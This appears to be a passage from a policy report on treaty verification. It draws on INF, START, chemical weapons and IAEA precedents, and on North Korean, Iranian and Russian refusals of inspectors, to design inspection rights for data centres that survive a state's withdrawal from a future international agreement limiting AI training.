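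Inspections might still have made some difference. A team that saw the missile on a mobile launcher in 2009 would have settled whether it was meant for ships or for use on land, a question that held up American analysts for years. Russia would have had to consider the risk of being seen, and might have had to move its tests somewhere less convenient. Regular visits would also have given the two governments more reason to talk. The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, did not meet between October 2003 and November 2016. Richter adds that when the accusations began in 2014, the two sides had no jointly collected data to help resolve them.

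So the claim is mostly wrong about detection. The United States discovered the missile through its own intelligence, and inspectors probably could not have confirmed the violation. The claim is more plausible about timing and about settling the dispute, but even there it assumes that Russia would have cooperated.

The INF inspectors had been good at finding known objects of a known size, but the treaty limited missiles by range, which is not visible from outside. A cap on the size of an AI training run poses the same problem, since the same chips can run a permitted job or a prohibited one.

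### The 2026 scores for treaty design

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 and placed both the INF and START treaties near the top. The paper was one result of a two-day event in April 2026. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, brought together about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students to work with its data.

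START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, was at the low end with 18.82.

The score combines six features of a treaty:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them
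- how many phases of a weapon's life the verification covers
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- what the treaty provides on national technical means

The first two count most and the next two somewhat less. Wan and colleagues chose these weights themselves, and an online tool lets users change them, so the five-point gap between START I and the INF Treaty is not very informative, though the larger gaps are more so. They attribute the high scores of the American–Soviet treaties to the danger of the weapons and to political symmetry, because each side had an equal incentive and ability to demand strict checks from the other. For AI they expect something less intrusive, such as reporting requirements and checks triggered by particular events.

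The scores are based on the treaties' written terms, not on how likely inspectors were to find a violation. The formula leaves out the number of visits, the number of sites and how long the inspection rights lasted. The INF Treaty therefore scores 53.74 both for 1990, when each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year, and for 2010, when neither side could make any and Russia was testing the 9M729 missile.

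## Whether inspection rights can bind a state that has withdrawn

A government can bind itself to admit inspectors after it leaves an agreement if it consents before leaving. Neither the INF Treaty nor START I contained such a commitment. Some other agreements gave inspectors access for ten years or more, but in nearly every case the access depended on the host remaining a member.

### What INF Article XV left out

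Article XV of the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* (the INF Treaty, 1987) has two paragraphs. The first made the treaty unlimited in duration. The second allowed either side to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing state had to give six months' notice and state what the events were. Those six months were the *notice period*, the time between a state's announcement that it will withdraw and the date it is no longer bound.

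Neither Article XV nor any other part of the treaty provided a right to inspect after withdrawal. Article XI gave each party a right to inspect the territory of "the other Party" to verify compliance with the treaty. A state that had withdrawn would no longer have been a party and would have had no treaty obligations left to verify. The inspection protocol could not have continued on its own either, because Article XVII made it an integral part of the treaty.

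The thirteen years of inspections were therefore a maximum. If the Soviet Union had given notice of withdrawal on 1 December 1990, the treaty would have ended on 1 June 1991, three weeks after the last SS-20 was destroyed. The United States would have lost all 125 short-notice visits of the following ten years.

### The general rule on treaties that end

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out the standard rules for how treaties begin, operate and end. China is a party. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

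Under Article 70, the end of a treaty releases the parties from "any obligation further to perform" it, but does not affect rights and obligations they have already created by carrying it out. The same applies to a state that withdraws from a multilateral treaty, from the date its withdrawal takes effect. These rules apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree".

A state that has withdrawn no longer has to perform the treaty, and admitting a new inspection team would be further performance. A lawyer for the inspecting side might argue that a quota of future visits is a right the parties have already created, but this argument is weak. An unpaid bill for a past visit is such a right, like the accounts that Washington and Moscow still had to settle when START I expired.

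The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the convention, acknowledged in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that lawyers disagreed about the legal basis of these leftover rights, and it declined to take a side. But it made clear that any conditions the parties write into the treaty, or agree on when one of them is about to leave, prevail over the general rule.

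A *survival clause* is a treaty provision that keeps named obligations binding after withdrawal or termination. The commission gave two examples. Under a 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships, liability for a nuclear accident continues for a period after the convention ends, for ships licensed while it was in force. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that leaves must still answer for what it did as a member. Both clauses concern ships and acts from the time when the treaty applied. A duty to admit foreign inspectors for years after withdrawal would be more demanding, and the commission gave no example of one, but Article 70 does not limit survival clauses to liability.

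A departing state could still try to escape the clause by invoking Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. This applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests a likely case for AI, in which a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A drafter can weaken this defence by naming that event in the text and providing that inspections continue regardless, because the departing state could then hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it.

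### Ten years at converted chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons plants or, with permission, convert them to peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the plants under rules in the convention's Verification Annex.

For ten years after the head of the OPCW certifies that a conversion is complete, the state must give inspectors "unimpeded access to the facility at any time". They can observe every area, activity and piece of equipment, and take samples to check for banned chemicals. On the rest of the plant site they have *managed access*, which lets them answer an agreed question while the host shields unrelated secrets. The state also reports on the plant every year. After the ten years, the OPCW's Executive Council decides what verification should continue.

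Under the ten-year rule, inspections continue only at plants that can still operate. If the owner destroys a plant, the OPCW confirms the destruction, then ends its regular inspections and removes its instruments. The United Nations counted 97 declared plants in 14 countries. By the end of 2018 the owners had destroyed 74 and converted 23, so the ten-year rule applied to roughly a quarter of them.

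The owner of a converted plant must destroy all its specialised equipment and remove the building features that distinguish it from an ordinary chemical plant. Negotiators still wanted ten years of access to the plant afterwards. The argument for continued access is stronger for a data centre that switches from prohibited training to permitted work, because it would keep all its chips.

Each plant's ten-year inspection period starts when that plant is certified. This avoids the weakness of START I, under which a site that closed late was open to inspectors for only a short time.

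This access, however, depends on membership. The duty to open the plant falls on a "State Party", and the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the Verification Annex is an integral part of the convention. Article XVI of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lets a member leave on 90 days' notice. It preserves the withdrawing state's duties under other international law, particularly the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, but it does not preserve inspections. A state could finish converting a plant, give notice the next day and be free of inspectors about three months later.

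### Safeguards that follow the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Only some of these checks, called safeguards, depend on membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material. The standard agreement remains in force only while the state belongs to the NPT, which it can leave on three months' notice. Carnegie Endowment (2015) called this a loophole and argued that safeguards should be irreversible. Carnegie Endowment (2018) compared the responses to Iraq and North Korea. The IAEA's board approved stronger inspection powers in 1997, after Iraq was found to have hidden nuclear work despite its safeguards agreement. Governments made no comparable change after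 North Korea left the NPT in 2003. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper by eleven governments for the treaty's 2026 review conference, still listed discouraging withdrawal among the unresolved issues.

Under item-specific safeguards, which are older than the NPT, a state agrees to inspections of particular reactors, fuel or equipment, often because a supplier requires them as a condition of sale. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT but accept IAEA inspections at the facilities they declare under such agreements, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. A state that left the NPT would still have to honour any such agreement in force, for as long as the agreement's own terms required.

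A standard comprehensive agreement suspends older item-specific agreements while it is in force. If it lapses, the older ones can apply again. Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy this with a narrower inspection contract that takes effect only if a state leaves the main agreement.

They could also make inspections a condition of AI chip exports. The buyer would have to admit inspectors for as long as the chips worked, whatever agreements it later joined or left. Nuclear safeguards similarly end when the material has been used up or diluted until it is unusable. For chips, the equivalent would be verified destruction or permanent disabling. This could work well for countries that import their chips, but it would do little about the United States and China, because American companies design most of the leading chips and Chinese companies make some of their own.

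### The three access periods in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set different periods for different kinds of access. A procedure for resolving disputes over access to sites would last 15 years. The IAEA would monitor production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and production of uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment, for 25 years. The main caps on enrichment were due to last 15 years, so some of the monitoring would have outlasted them by five or ten years.

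The longest periods covered the earliest stages of production. A secret enrichment plant needs a supply of uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors who can account for both have less need to search the whole country. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be to keep counting chips after inspectors stop checking what each data centre is running.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a set of political commitments with no withdrawal article. Iran had stated that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side. The United States left in May 2018, which led Iranian officials to raise the possibility of leaving the NPT. Evans's *Going, Going, Gone* examines that possibility. Iran later cut back the inspectors' access, long before any of the three periods was over.

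| Arrangement | Length of access | If the state withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| INF short-notice visits and portal monitoring | 13 years from entry into force | Ends |
| Converted chemical weapons plants | 10 years from each plant's certification, then as the OPCW's council decides | Ends |
| Comprehensive IAEA safeguards | As long as the state is in the NPT | Ends |
| Item-specific IAEA safeguards | Set in each agreement | Survives withdrawal from the NPT |
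| 2015 Iran deal | 15, 20 or 25 years | No legal duty to continue |

### How the AI drafts handle withdrawal

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a withdrawal article much like the INF Treaty's, with the same "extraordinary events" test but 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must help to certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable, under supervision, its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster above the 16-H100 limit. Scher and colleagues say that this goes beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, has nearly identical terms.

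Neither text gives inspectors a right to return after the 12 months. If everything has gone as planned, they would have little to inspect just after that period ends. But the state could later buy or build new chips, and the other countries would have to rely on their own intelligence to find out.

Both drafts would let members take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes, against anyone close to building superintelligence, expressly including states that have withdrawn. It is doubtful whether a state can validly agree in advance to be attacked. The Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot contract out of. Most lawyers count the ban on aggression as such a norm, but a right of inspection would not conflict with it.

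A voting rule could let the state block inspections even before it leaves. Scher and colleagues require the Executive Council to approve challenge inspections (searches of suspected sites) by consensus. The council would start with two members, the United States and China. Either could announce its withdrawal and then veto searches of its own territory throughout the notice period, unless another rule excluded it from the vote. The related draft largely avoids this problem because its 15-member council decides by majority.

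The 12-month plan also asks a great deal of a government that is leaving in order to build powerful AI, since it would have to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work, and mention North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. They list some stronger options:

- switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters
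- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences
- important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew

These measures would need less cooperation from the departing state than inspections would, so governments may be less willing to accept them.

Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal. He considers a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause. His agreement would run for five years, with a possible two-year extension, and would also not provide for inspections after a member left.

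Four months' notice is fairly short. According to Finke, it falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. New START required three months and START I six. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12, and a state that is at war when its notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. Arms control obligations rarely continue past the notice period in this way, although no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

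The two proposals differ because Finke wants members to be able to leave quickly enough to keep up with an outsider, while Scher and colleagues want to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. An inspection tail could ease the conflict between these aims. A state could be free to train large models again after four months, while the others could still see what its declared data centres were doing for some years afterwards.

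### Three legal forms for a surviving right

Before choosing a legal form, negotiators have to decide which obligations still bind a state after it withdraws. If the limit on training continues along with the inspections, the state has not really left, and the inspection period amounts to a longer notice period. If only the inspections continue, inspectors can no longer find a violation of the limit. They can only report what the site is doing, which gives the other countries warning. A government that insists on a right to withdraw is more likely to accept the second arrangement, because it leaves the state with fewer obligations.

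The simplest way to bind a state that has withdrawn is a survival clause in the main agreement. Every member accepts the clause by joining, so no state can take the benefits of the agreement without also accepting inspections after withdrawal. But a state that leaves because its "supreme interests" are in danger will probably claim that the inspections endanger them too. The clause therefore has to say explicitly that the right of withdrawal does not extend to the inspection articles.

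A separate inspection protocol would be a treaty with its own term. It must not be an integral part of the main agreement, as the INF protocols were of the INF Treaty. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state normally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A protocol that ran for a fixed term and expressly ruled out withdrawal would bind states more firmly. However, a government could ratify the main agreement but never the protocol. Negotiators could prevent this by making the main agreement take effect for a state only once it had ratified both.

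The third form is a contract between each state and an inspection agency, on the model of IAEA safeguards. The contract need not depend on the state's membership of the main agreement, or even of the agency. When North Korea gave up its IAEA membership in 1994, its safeguards agreement remained legally in force. A second Vienna convention, the *1986 VCLTIO*, has a section on the consequences of terminating treaties with international organisations, as the first does for treaties between states. A departing state might also find it easier to admit a neutral agency than its rival's officials.

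However, no agency like the IAEA exists for AI, and one might not accept the task. Under the rules for item-specific safeguards, which IAEA (2026) reprints, the IAEA takes on an inspection task only if the procedures are essentially consistent with its own. A contract with an agency also does not guarantee that inspection rights survive withdrawal. Comprehensive safeguards agreements are such contracts, and they lapse when a state withdraws from the NPT. Whether the rights survive depends on whether the contract's duration clause refers to the main agreement.

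A state can also sign a replacement agreement before it leaves. Britain signed a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA in June 2018, well before it left Euratom, the European nuclear body that had been responsible for its safeguards. Britain wanted inspections to continue, but a state leaving an AI agreement might not.

For the United States and China, a survival clause seems the best of the three forms because it needs no new institution and no second ratification. They could add an agency contract later. Under any of the forms, inspectors could not force their way into a data centre if the host refused. But the refusal would breach international law, and the other countries could lawfully respond, for example by withholding chips or services they had promised.

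### Immunities and the host's own laws

If a right of inspection is to continue after a treaty stops binding a state, the inspectors' immunities must continue too. The immunities in START I did not cover teams that arrived after the treaty expired, and Senator Lugar's bill was meant to fill that gap.

The IAEA's legal protections for inspectors are partly independent of any one safeguards agreement. Many states have joined a general agreement on the agency's privileges and immunities, which protects inspectors in those states. Other states must grant whatever protection the agency needs to do its job. An AI agency could have a similar standing agreement, which would not end when a state left the AI treaty.

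A host could respect every inspector's immunity and still block inspections by refusing visas. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must give listed inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. In an AI agreement, the host could issue visas at the start of the notice period that last until the end of the inspection period after withdrawal.

Most large data centres belong to companies, so the host government also needs the power to make the owners open them. Article VII of the OPCW convention requires members to pass the necessary national laws. The US implementing law requires officials to seek a warrant if a site's owner refuses consent. India's law defines an inspector as someone whom the OPCW has designated to carry out an inspection "in accordance with the Convention". If an AI law used similar wording, a company could argue after the state withdrew that no such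 inspections existed any more and that the inspectors had no authority.

The national law should therefore explicitly include the fixed inspection period and remain in force until that period ends, even if the state has withdrawn from the agreement. Governments could also make inspectors' access a condition of the operator's licence and require any buyer of the site to accept the same condition. Parliament should pass these measures before the agreement takes effect. It could still repeal the law later. Repeal would not excuse the state under international law for refusing inspections, but it could keep the inspectors out.

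### Draft wording

The survival clause below is for an agreement between the United States and China that other states could join. When a state withdraws, the training limits lapse, but it must still declare its sites and admit inspectors for N months. The negotiators would have to settle the value of N.

The trigger covers suspension as well as withdrawal, because a state can stop inspections without leaving, as Russia did under New START in 2022. Under the draft, a state that takes back its notice of withdrawal and later decides to leave after all must also serve the full notice period again. The Vienna Convention lets a state take back a notice at any time before it takes effect. Ford recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea suspended its NPT notice in June 1993, just before it took effect, and completed its withdrawal in January 2003.

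The list of sites covers the 24 months before the notice of withdrawal, so that a state cannot remove a data centre from the list shortly before it withdraws. In return for accepting visits, the departing state can visit the other parties' sites. The inspection period has a fixed end date, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention's, because a government may refuse a period that others can extend indefinitely.

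1. **Trigger.** An inspection period begins for a Party on the day its withdrawal takes effect. If a Party suspends this Agreement or stops admitting inspectors, the period begins on that day. A Party that revokes a notice of withdrawal must give full notice again before it can leave.

2. **Closed sites.** If a Party closes a declared site while it remains in this Agreement, an inspection period for that site begins when inspectors certify the closure. If the Party later withdraws, the later of the two end dates applies to the site.

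3. **Sites after withdrawal or suspension.** The Party shall admit inspectors to every site that it declared at any time in the 24 months before it gave notice or suspended this Agreement. It shall also admit them to any site that has since received AI chips from one of those sites.

4. **Survival.** Withdrawal, suspension or termination does not release a Party from this Article, or from the Articles on declarations, inspection procedures and quotas, confidentiality, immunities, costs and disputes, until the inspection period ends. The right of withdrawal does not extend to these Articles. A change in the AI capabilities of any state, whether or not it is a Party, is not a ground for ending them.

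5. **Reciprocity.** Any Party that sends inspectors under this Article shall admit the same number of visits by the withdrawing state, under the same procedures.

6. **End date.** The inspection period ends N months after it begins. If the host refuses access, the period lengthens by the number of days of refusal, up to a total of 180 days. No Party or body may extend it further without the host's consent.

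7. **Early end.** The inspection period ends early if the inspectors certify that the host has destroyed or permanently disabled all the AI chips covered by this Article, if the host resumes full performance of this Agreement, or if a new agreement with at least equal access enters into force for it. All the other Parties may also agree in writing to end it. The host has no vote on any of these decisions.

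## How states have treated inspectors when leaving or suspending agreements

One objection to a survival clause is that a state that has decided to leave will shut inspectors out whatever it signed. North Korea, Iran and Russia have all shut inspectors out this century, and each first did so while the agreement that admitted the inspectors was still in force.

### North Korea, 2002 and 2009

From 1994, IAEA inspectors stayed permanently at the Yongbyon nuclear complex to confirm that North Korea had frozen work at its reactors and at its reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States, North Korea was to receive new power reactors in return for the freeze, and heavy fuel oil until the reactors were ready. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and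 the consortium behind the reactor project decided to stop the oil shipments from December.

On 12 December North Korea said that it was ending the freeze because the oil had stopped, and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives a day-by-day account of what followed. On 21 December the North Koreans cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day they cut the seals and disabled the cameras at a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by 24 December they had done the same at the reprocessing plant. On 27 December the government told the inspectors to leave. The two who remained were due to fly out on 31 December. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT took effect, by its own account, on 11 January 2003.

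North Korea argued that the inspectors' job had ended with the freeze, which was a matter between it and Washington. The IAEA replied, on good legal grounds, that a separate safeguards agreement was still in force and required inspectors to be there with or without the freeze, but this did not change North Korea's conduct.

The inspectors returned four years later. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and in February 2007 it agreed with five other countries to shut down Yongbyon and invite the IAEA back. An earlier statement from the same talks had promised North Korea economic aid and security guarantees. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, a team confirmed in July that five facilities had shut down, and it installed seals and monitoring equipment.

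These visits are the closest recorded case to post-withdrawal inspections, since North Korea considered itself outside the NPT, although the treaty's members have never issued an agreed statement on its status. But the inspectors came under a new invitation and had no right of access left over from the treaty, so they could stay only as long as the deal lasted. In September 2008 North Korea had them remove their seals from the reprocessing plant. On 14 April 2009 it ended all cooperation, and the inspectors left two days later (IAEA, 2009). The Associated Press (2009) attributed the decision to anger at the UN Security Council's criticism of a missile launch.

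The IAEA's access had lasted 21 months, and it has had none since. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that North Korea was estimated to have a few dozen warheads and that activity at Yongbyon was increasing rapidly (Euronews 2026).

### Iran since February 2021

Iran reduced inspectors' access in stages while remaining a member of the NPT. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) quotes a letter of 15 February 2021 in which Iran listed eight kinds of monitoring that it would stop on 23 February. Most came from the 2015 nuclear deal. They included the monitoring of centrifuge parts and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. The IAEA objected that one item, the early notification of new nuclear facilities, was a legal duty that Iran could not drop on its own.

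The two sides then compromised. The IAEA's cameras kept recording, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal, and inspectors would see them only if Iran returned to the deal. Iran let technicians service the equipment every three months. The arrangement lasted about 15 months, though an incident at a centrifuge workshop in June 2021 destroyed some of the data and left a serious gap. In June 2022 Iran announced that the 27 cameras would be removed. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* of 9 June 2022 warned that the agency could make up for an interruption of three to four weeks at most, unless much stricter checks followed.

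On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency after that decision, on 2 July.

Iran still allowed some inspections after that. In August it offered to consider requests to visit undamaged sites case by case, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In November Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors had since visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the Iranian news agency IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*.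 On 20 November the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, although Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) states that the agency cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. The last estimate, for the day the first attacks began, included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors would normally verify such material every month. They have lost what the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material has been, and would have to reconstruct what happened in the meantime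 even if Iran restored their access.

The dispute was unresolved in late November 2026. Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). A senior member of Iran's parliament said parliament could quickly pass a law to leave the NPT if the leadership decided to, the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported on 23 November.

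### Russia under New START

On 8 August 2022 Russia stopped American inspections under New START. It said the travel restrictions that the United States had imposed after the invasion of Ukraine deprived Russian inspectors of their right to visit American sites. It also said it remained committed to the treaty. The two sides arranged to meet in Cairo that November to discuss restarting inspections, but Russia called off the meeting the day before.

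Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START altogether on 21 February 2023, citing hostile Western actions. The defence ministry said that Russia would still observe the limits on warheads and delivery vehicles. In June, according to NTI, the United States announced in response that it would withhold its own data and notifications and suspend Russian inspections. Both sides remained in the treaty, but neither inspected the other again before it expired in February 2026. Each side was allowed 18 inspections a year, so each gave up about 63 over those three and a half years.

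### The contrast with 2001

| Case | Position of the state | What inspectors lost |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, December 2002 | Left the NPT two weeks later | All access, including to 8,000 spent fuel rods |
| North Korea, April 2009 | Outside the NPT, by its own account | All access to Yongbyon |
| Iran, since February 2021 | Still in the NPT | Centrifuge workshops in 2021; nearly everything else from June 2025 |
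| Russia, August 2022 to February 2026 | In New START until it expired | About 63 visits |
| INF parties, May 2001 | All still in the treaty | Nothing before the agreed end date |

The INF inspectors left on schedule. Until then, both sides still benefited from access, and neither was leaving the treaty. Russia also had START I inspections to protect, and could expect any precedent for expelling inspectors to harm it. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a state that wants to be free of an agreement would treat inspectors.

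The objection is right that signed agreements did not secure access. North Korea and Iran both had binding safeguards agreements when they turned inspectors away, and Russia had a treaty that it said it was still observing. But "whatever it signed" goes too far, because access varied with the surrounding bargain. North Korea readmitted inspectors when it was offered aid, and Iran reopened some sites in the autumn of 2025, a few months after being bombed. None of the three had promised to admit inspectors for a fixed period after leaving, so no case directly tests a survival clause. I think the record suggests that states would need some reason besides the law to honour such a clause.

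### What could hold access in place

Reciprocity is the easiest way to support continued inspections, because the departing state keeps its inspectors in the other countries for as long as it admits theirs. A government about to resume large training runs would presumably like to know whether its rivals are doing the same. But reciprocity can fail, as it did with Russia. Once Russia believed, or said it believed, that its own inspectors could not travel, it had a reason to stop the visits, and the American response then removed whatever Russia might have gained by resuming them. Reciprocity also gives little to a state that is well ahead and expects to learn nothing from its rivals' data centres.

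Making chip sales conditional on inspections is a stronger inducement for a state that depends on imports. The same condition could cover replacing and servicing the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining an agreement. Bushehr may be a small example of how this works, since it runs on Russian uranium and is the only Iranian plant that inspectors still visit. This is weak evidence, because the plant was also of less military interest than the enrichment sites and its reactor was not directly hit.

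Suppliers stopped North Korea's fuel oil to punish a different violation, which gave North Korea its reason for expelling the inspectors. Chip exporters would risk the same result if they stopped supplies to punish the departing state for something else. If they kept supplying chips, they would be equipping a country no longer bound by any limit on training. A state planning to leave could also stockpile chips and spare parts first.

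No existing agreement seems to use a deposit for this purpose, but the idea is easy to describe. Each state pays a sum to a neutral holder when it joins and forfeits the money if it refuses inspectors. The timing of repayment matters. Suppose that a state deposits $12 billion and gets it back in equal monthly instalments over a 36-month inspection period. After 30 months it has only

12 × 6/36 = $2 billion

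left to lose, so the incentive fades just as its new projects are maturing. Repaying everything on the last day would keep the full $12 billion at stake throughout. Even so, a government that sees a lead in AI as decisive would write off the money. It might also doubt that the holder would stay neutral. Western governments froze much of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022 over Ukraine, and China would probably think of that before sending billions abroad.

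If a departing state's chips were in third countries, inspectors would need permission only from the host country, which would still be a party to the agreement. Of these supports, only this one works against a government that has stopped cooperating. However, it covers only the chips that are abroad. A state could keep its most sensitive work at home from the start and move the rest before giving notice, and the host country would come under pressure from both sides. The United States and China are the two states least likely to accept such an arrangement for their main data centres.

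Finke assumes that, unless the great powers could switch off each other's chips, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and he notes that reputation matters most to a state that still expects to gain from trade. The international responses in the nuclear cases are discouraging. After North Korea left the NPT, the Security Council "expressed its concern". On 10 June 2026, the IAEA's board passed a resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, telling Iran that it could not unilaterally suspend its safeguards agreement. Five months later, Iran had still not opened the bombed sites. In April 2009 and November 2025, states responded to criticism from international bodies by cutting access further. If the United States or China left an agreement, it could also veto any action by the Security Council.

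Force is worse at preserving access, whatever it may do to the programme itself. Inspectors were due to make their first visit to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the 2025 attacks began, but had to cancel. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, and in November it said it was "increasingly concerned" (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran now also worries that information it gives the IAEA could be misused, and a government that expects air strikes has reason not to hand over an up-to-date list of sites.

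Some drafts of an AI agreement permit attacks on states that have withdrawn. Under these drafts, a departing state would have to give inspectors the location and condition of its data centres while the other parties kept the right to bomb them. The agreement could address this problem by ruling out attacks on any site for as long as inspectors have full access to it. That would give the host a reason to let them in, although it would have to trust the other parties to keep their promise.

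### Refusal as a warning

Supporters of a fixed inspection period can argue that it is useful even if the host refuses to honour it. Either inspectors get in and see what is happening, or the host turns them away and so warns the other countries that something may be wrong. Without a right of access, a closed data centre would look the same whether or not it was hiding anything.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Take a departing state that has, in its rivals' view, a 20 per cent chance of hiding a dangerous project. Suppose that it would refuse inspectors 90 per cent of the time if it were hiding one, and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. After a refusal, the chance of a hidden project is

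(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose that relations are so bad that an innocent state would refuse half the time. The same refusal then raises the chance only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31.

These numbers are invented, but the two cases resemble those of North Korea and Russia. In December 2002 North Korea made its intentions clear when it cut the seals on its plutonium and said that it would restart the reactor within one or two months. Russia stopped inspections during the war in Ukraine, in a dispute over flights and visas, but said that it was keeping to the limits. The United States then accused Russia of failing to allow inspections, hold meetings and provide data. Nobody could tell from the refusal alone whether Russia had deployed extra warheads.

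Iran falls somewhere between them. It may be concealing uranium, or it may fear that inspections will be followed by more bombing, or both. Satellite photographs have not resolved this. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not see what the vehicles were carrying.

Drafters can make a refusal to admit inspectors more informative by removing innocent reasons for it. An AI agreement could exempt inspectors' visas, flights and payments from sanctions, which would have addressed Russia's stated complaint. It could also let the host postpone a visit once, for a few days, in a real emergency, and have an individual inspector replaced without blocking the whole team. In 2025 Iran withdrew its approval of two experienced inspectors because they had taken pages about the Fordow enrichment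 plant to Vienna, which the IAEA said they did by mistake.

A warning also has to arrive early enough to be of use. Nearly four years passed between the expulsion of 2002 and North Korea's first nuclear test, and the other countries still did not prevent it. A state leaving an AI agreement might already have its data centres and chips in place. With 100,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed, a training run a hundred times the size of Scher and colleagues' limit would take

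10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 5 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 23 days. If inspectors came once a month, the host could start the run the day after a visit and finish it before it had to refuse the next one. Refusal is therefore a better alarm for slow preparations, such as installing chips at a closed site, than for a single training run.

### The sovereignty objection

A different objection is that states will not join an agreement they cannot fully leave. Finke gives the main reason to take this seriously for AI. Governments are likely to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits more quickly than in most other areas of policy, so they will want a plausible way out. He expects them to be more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

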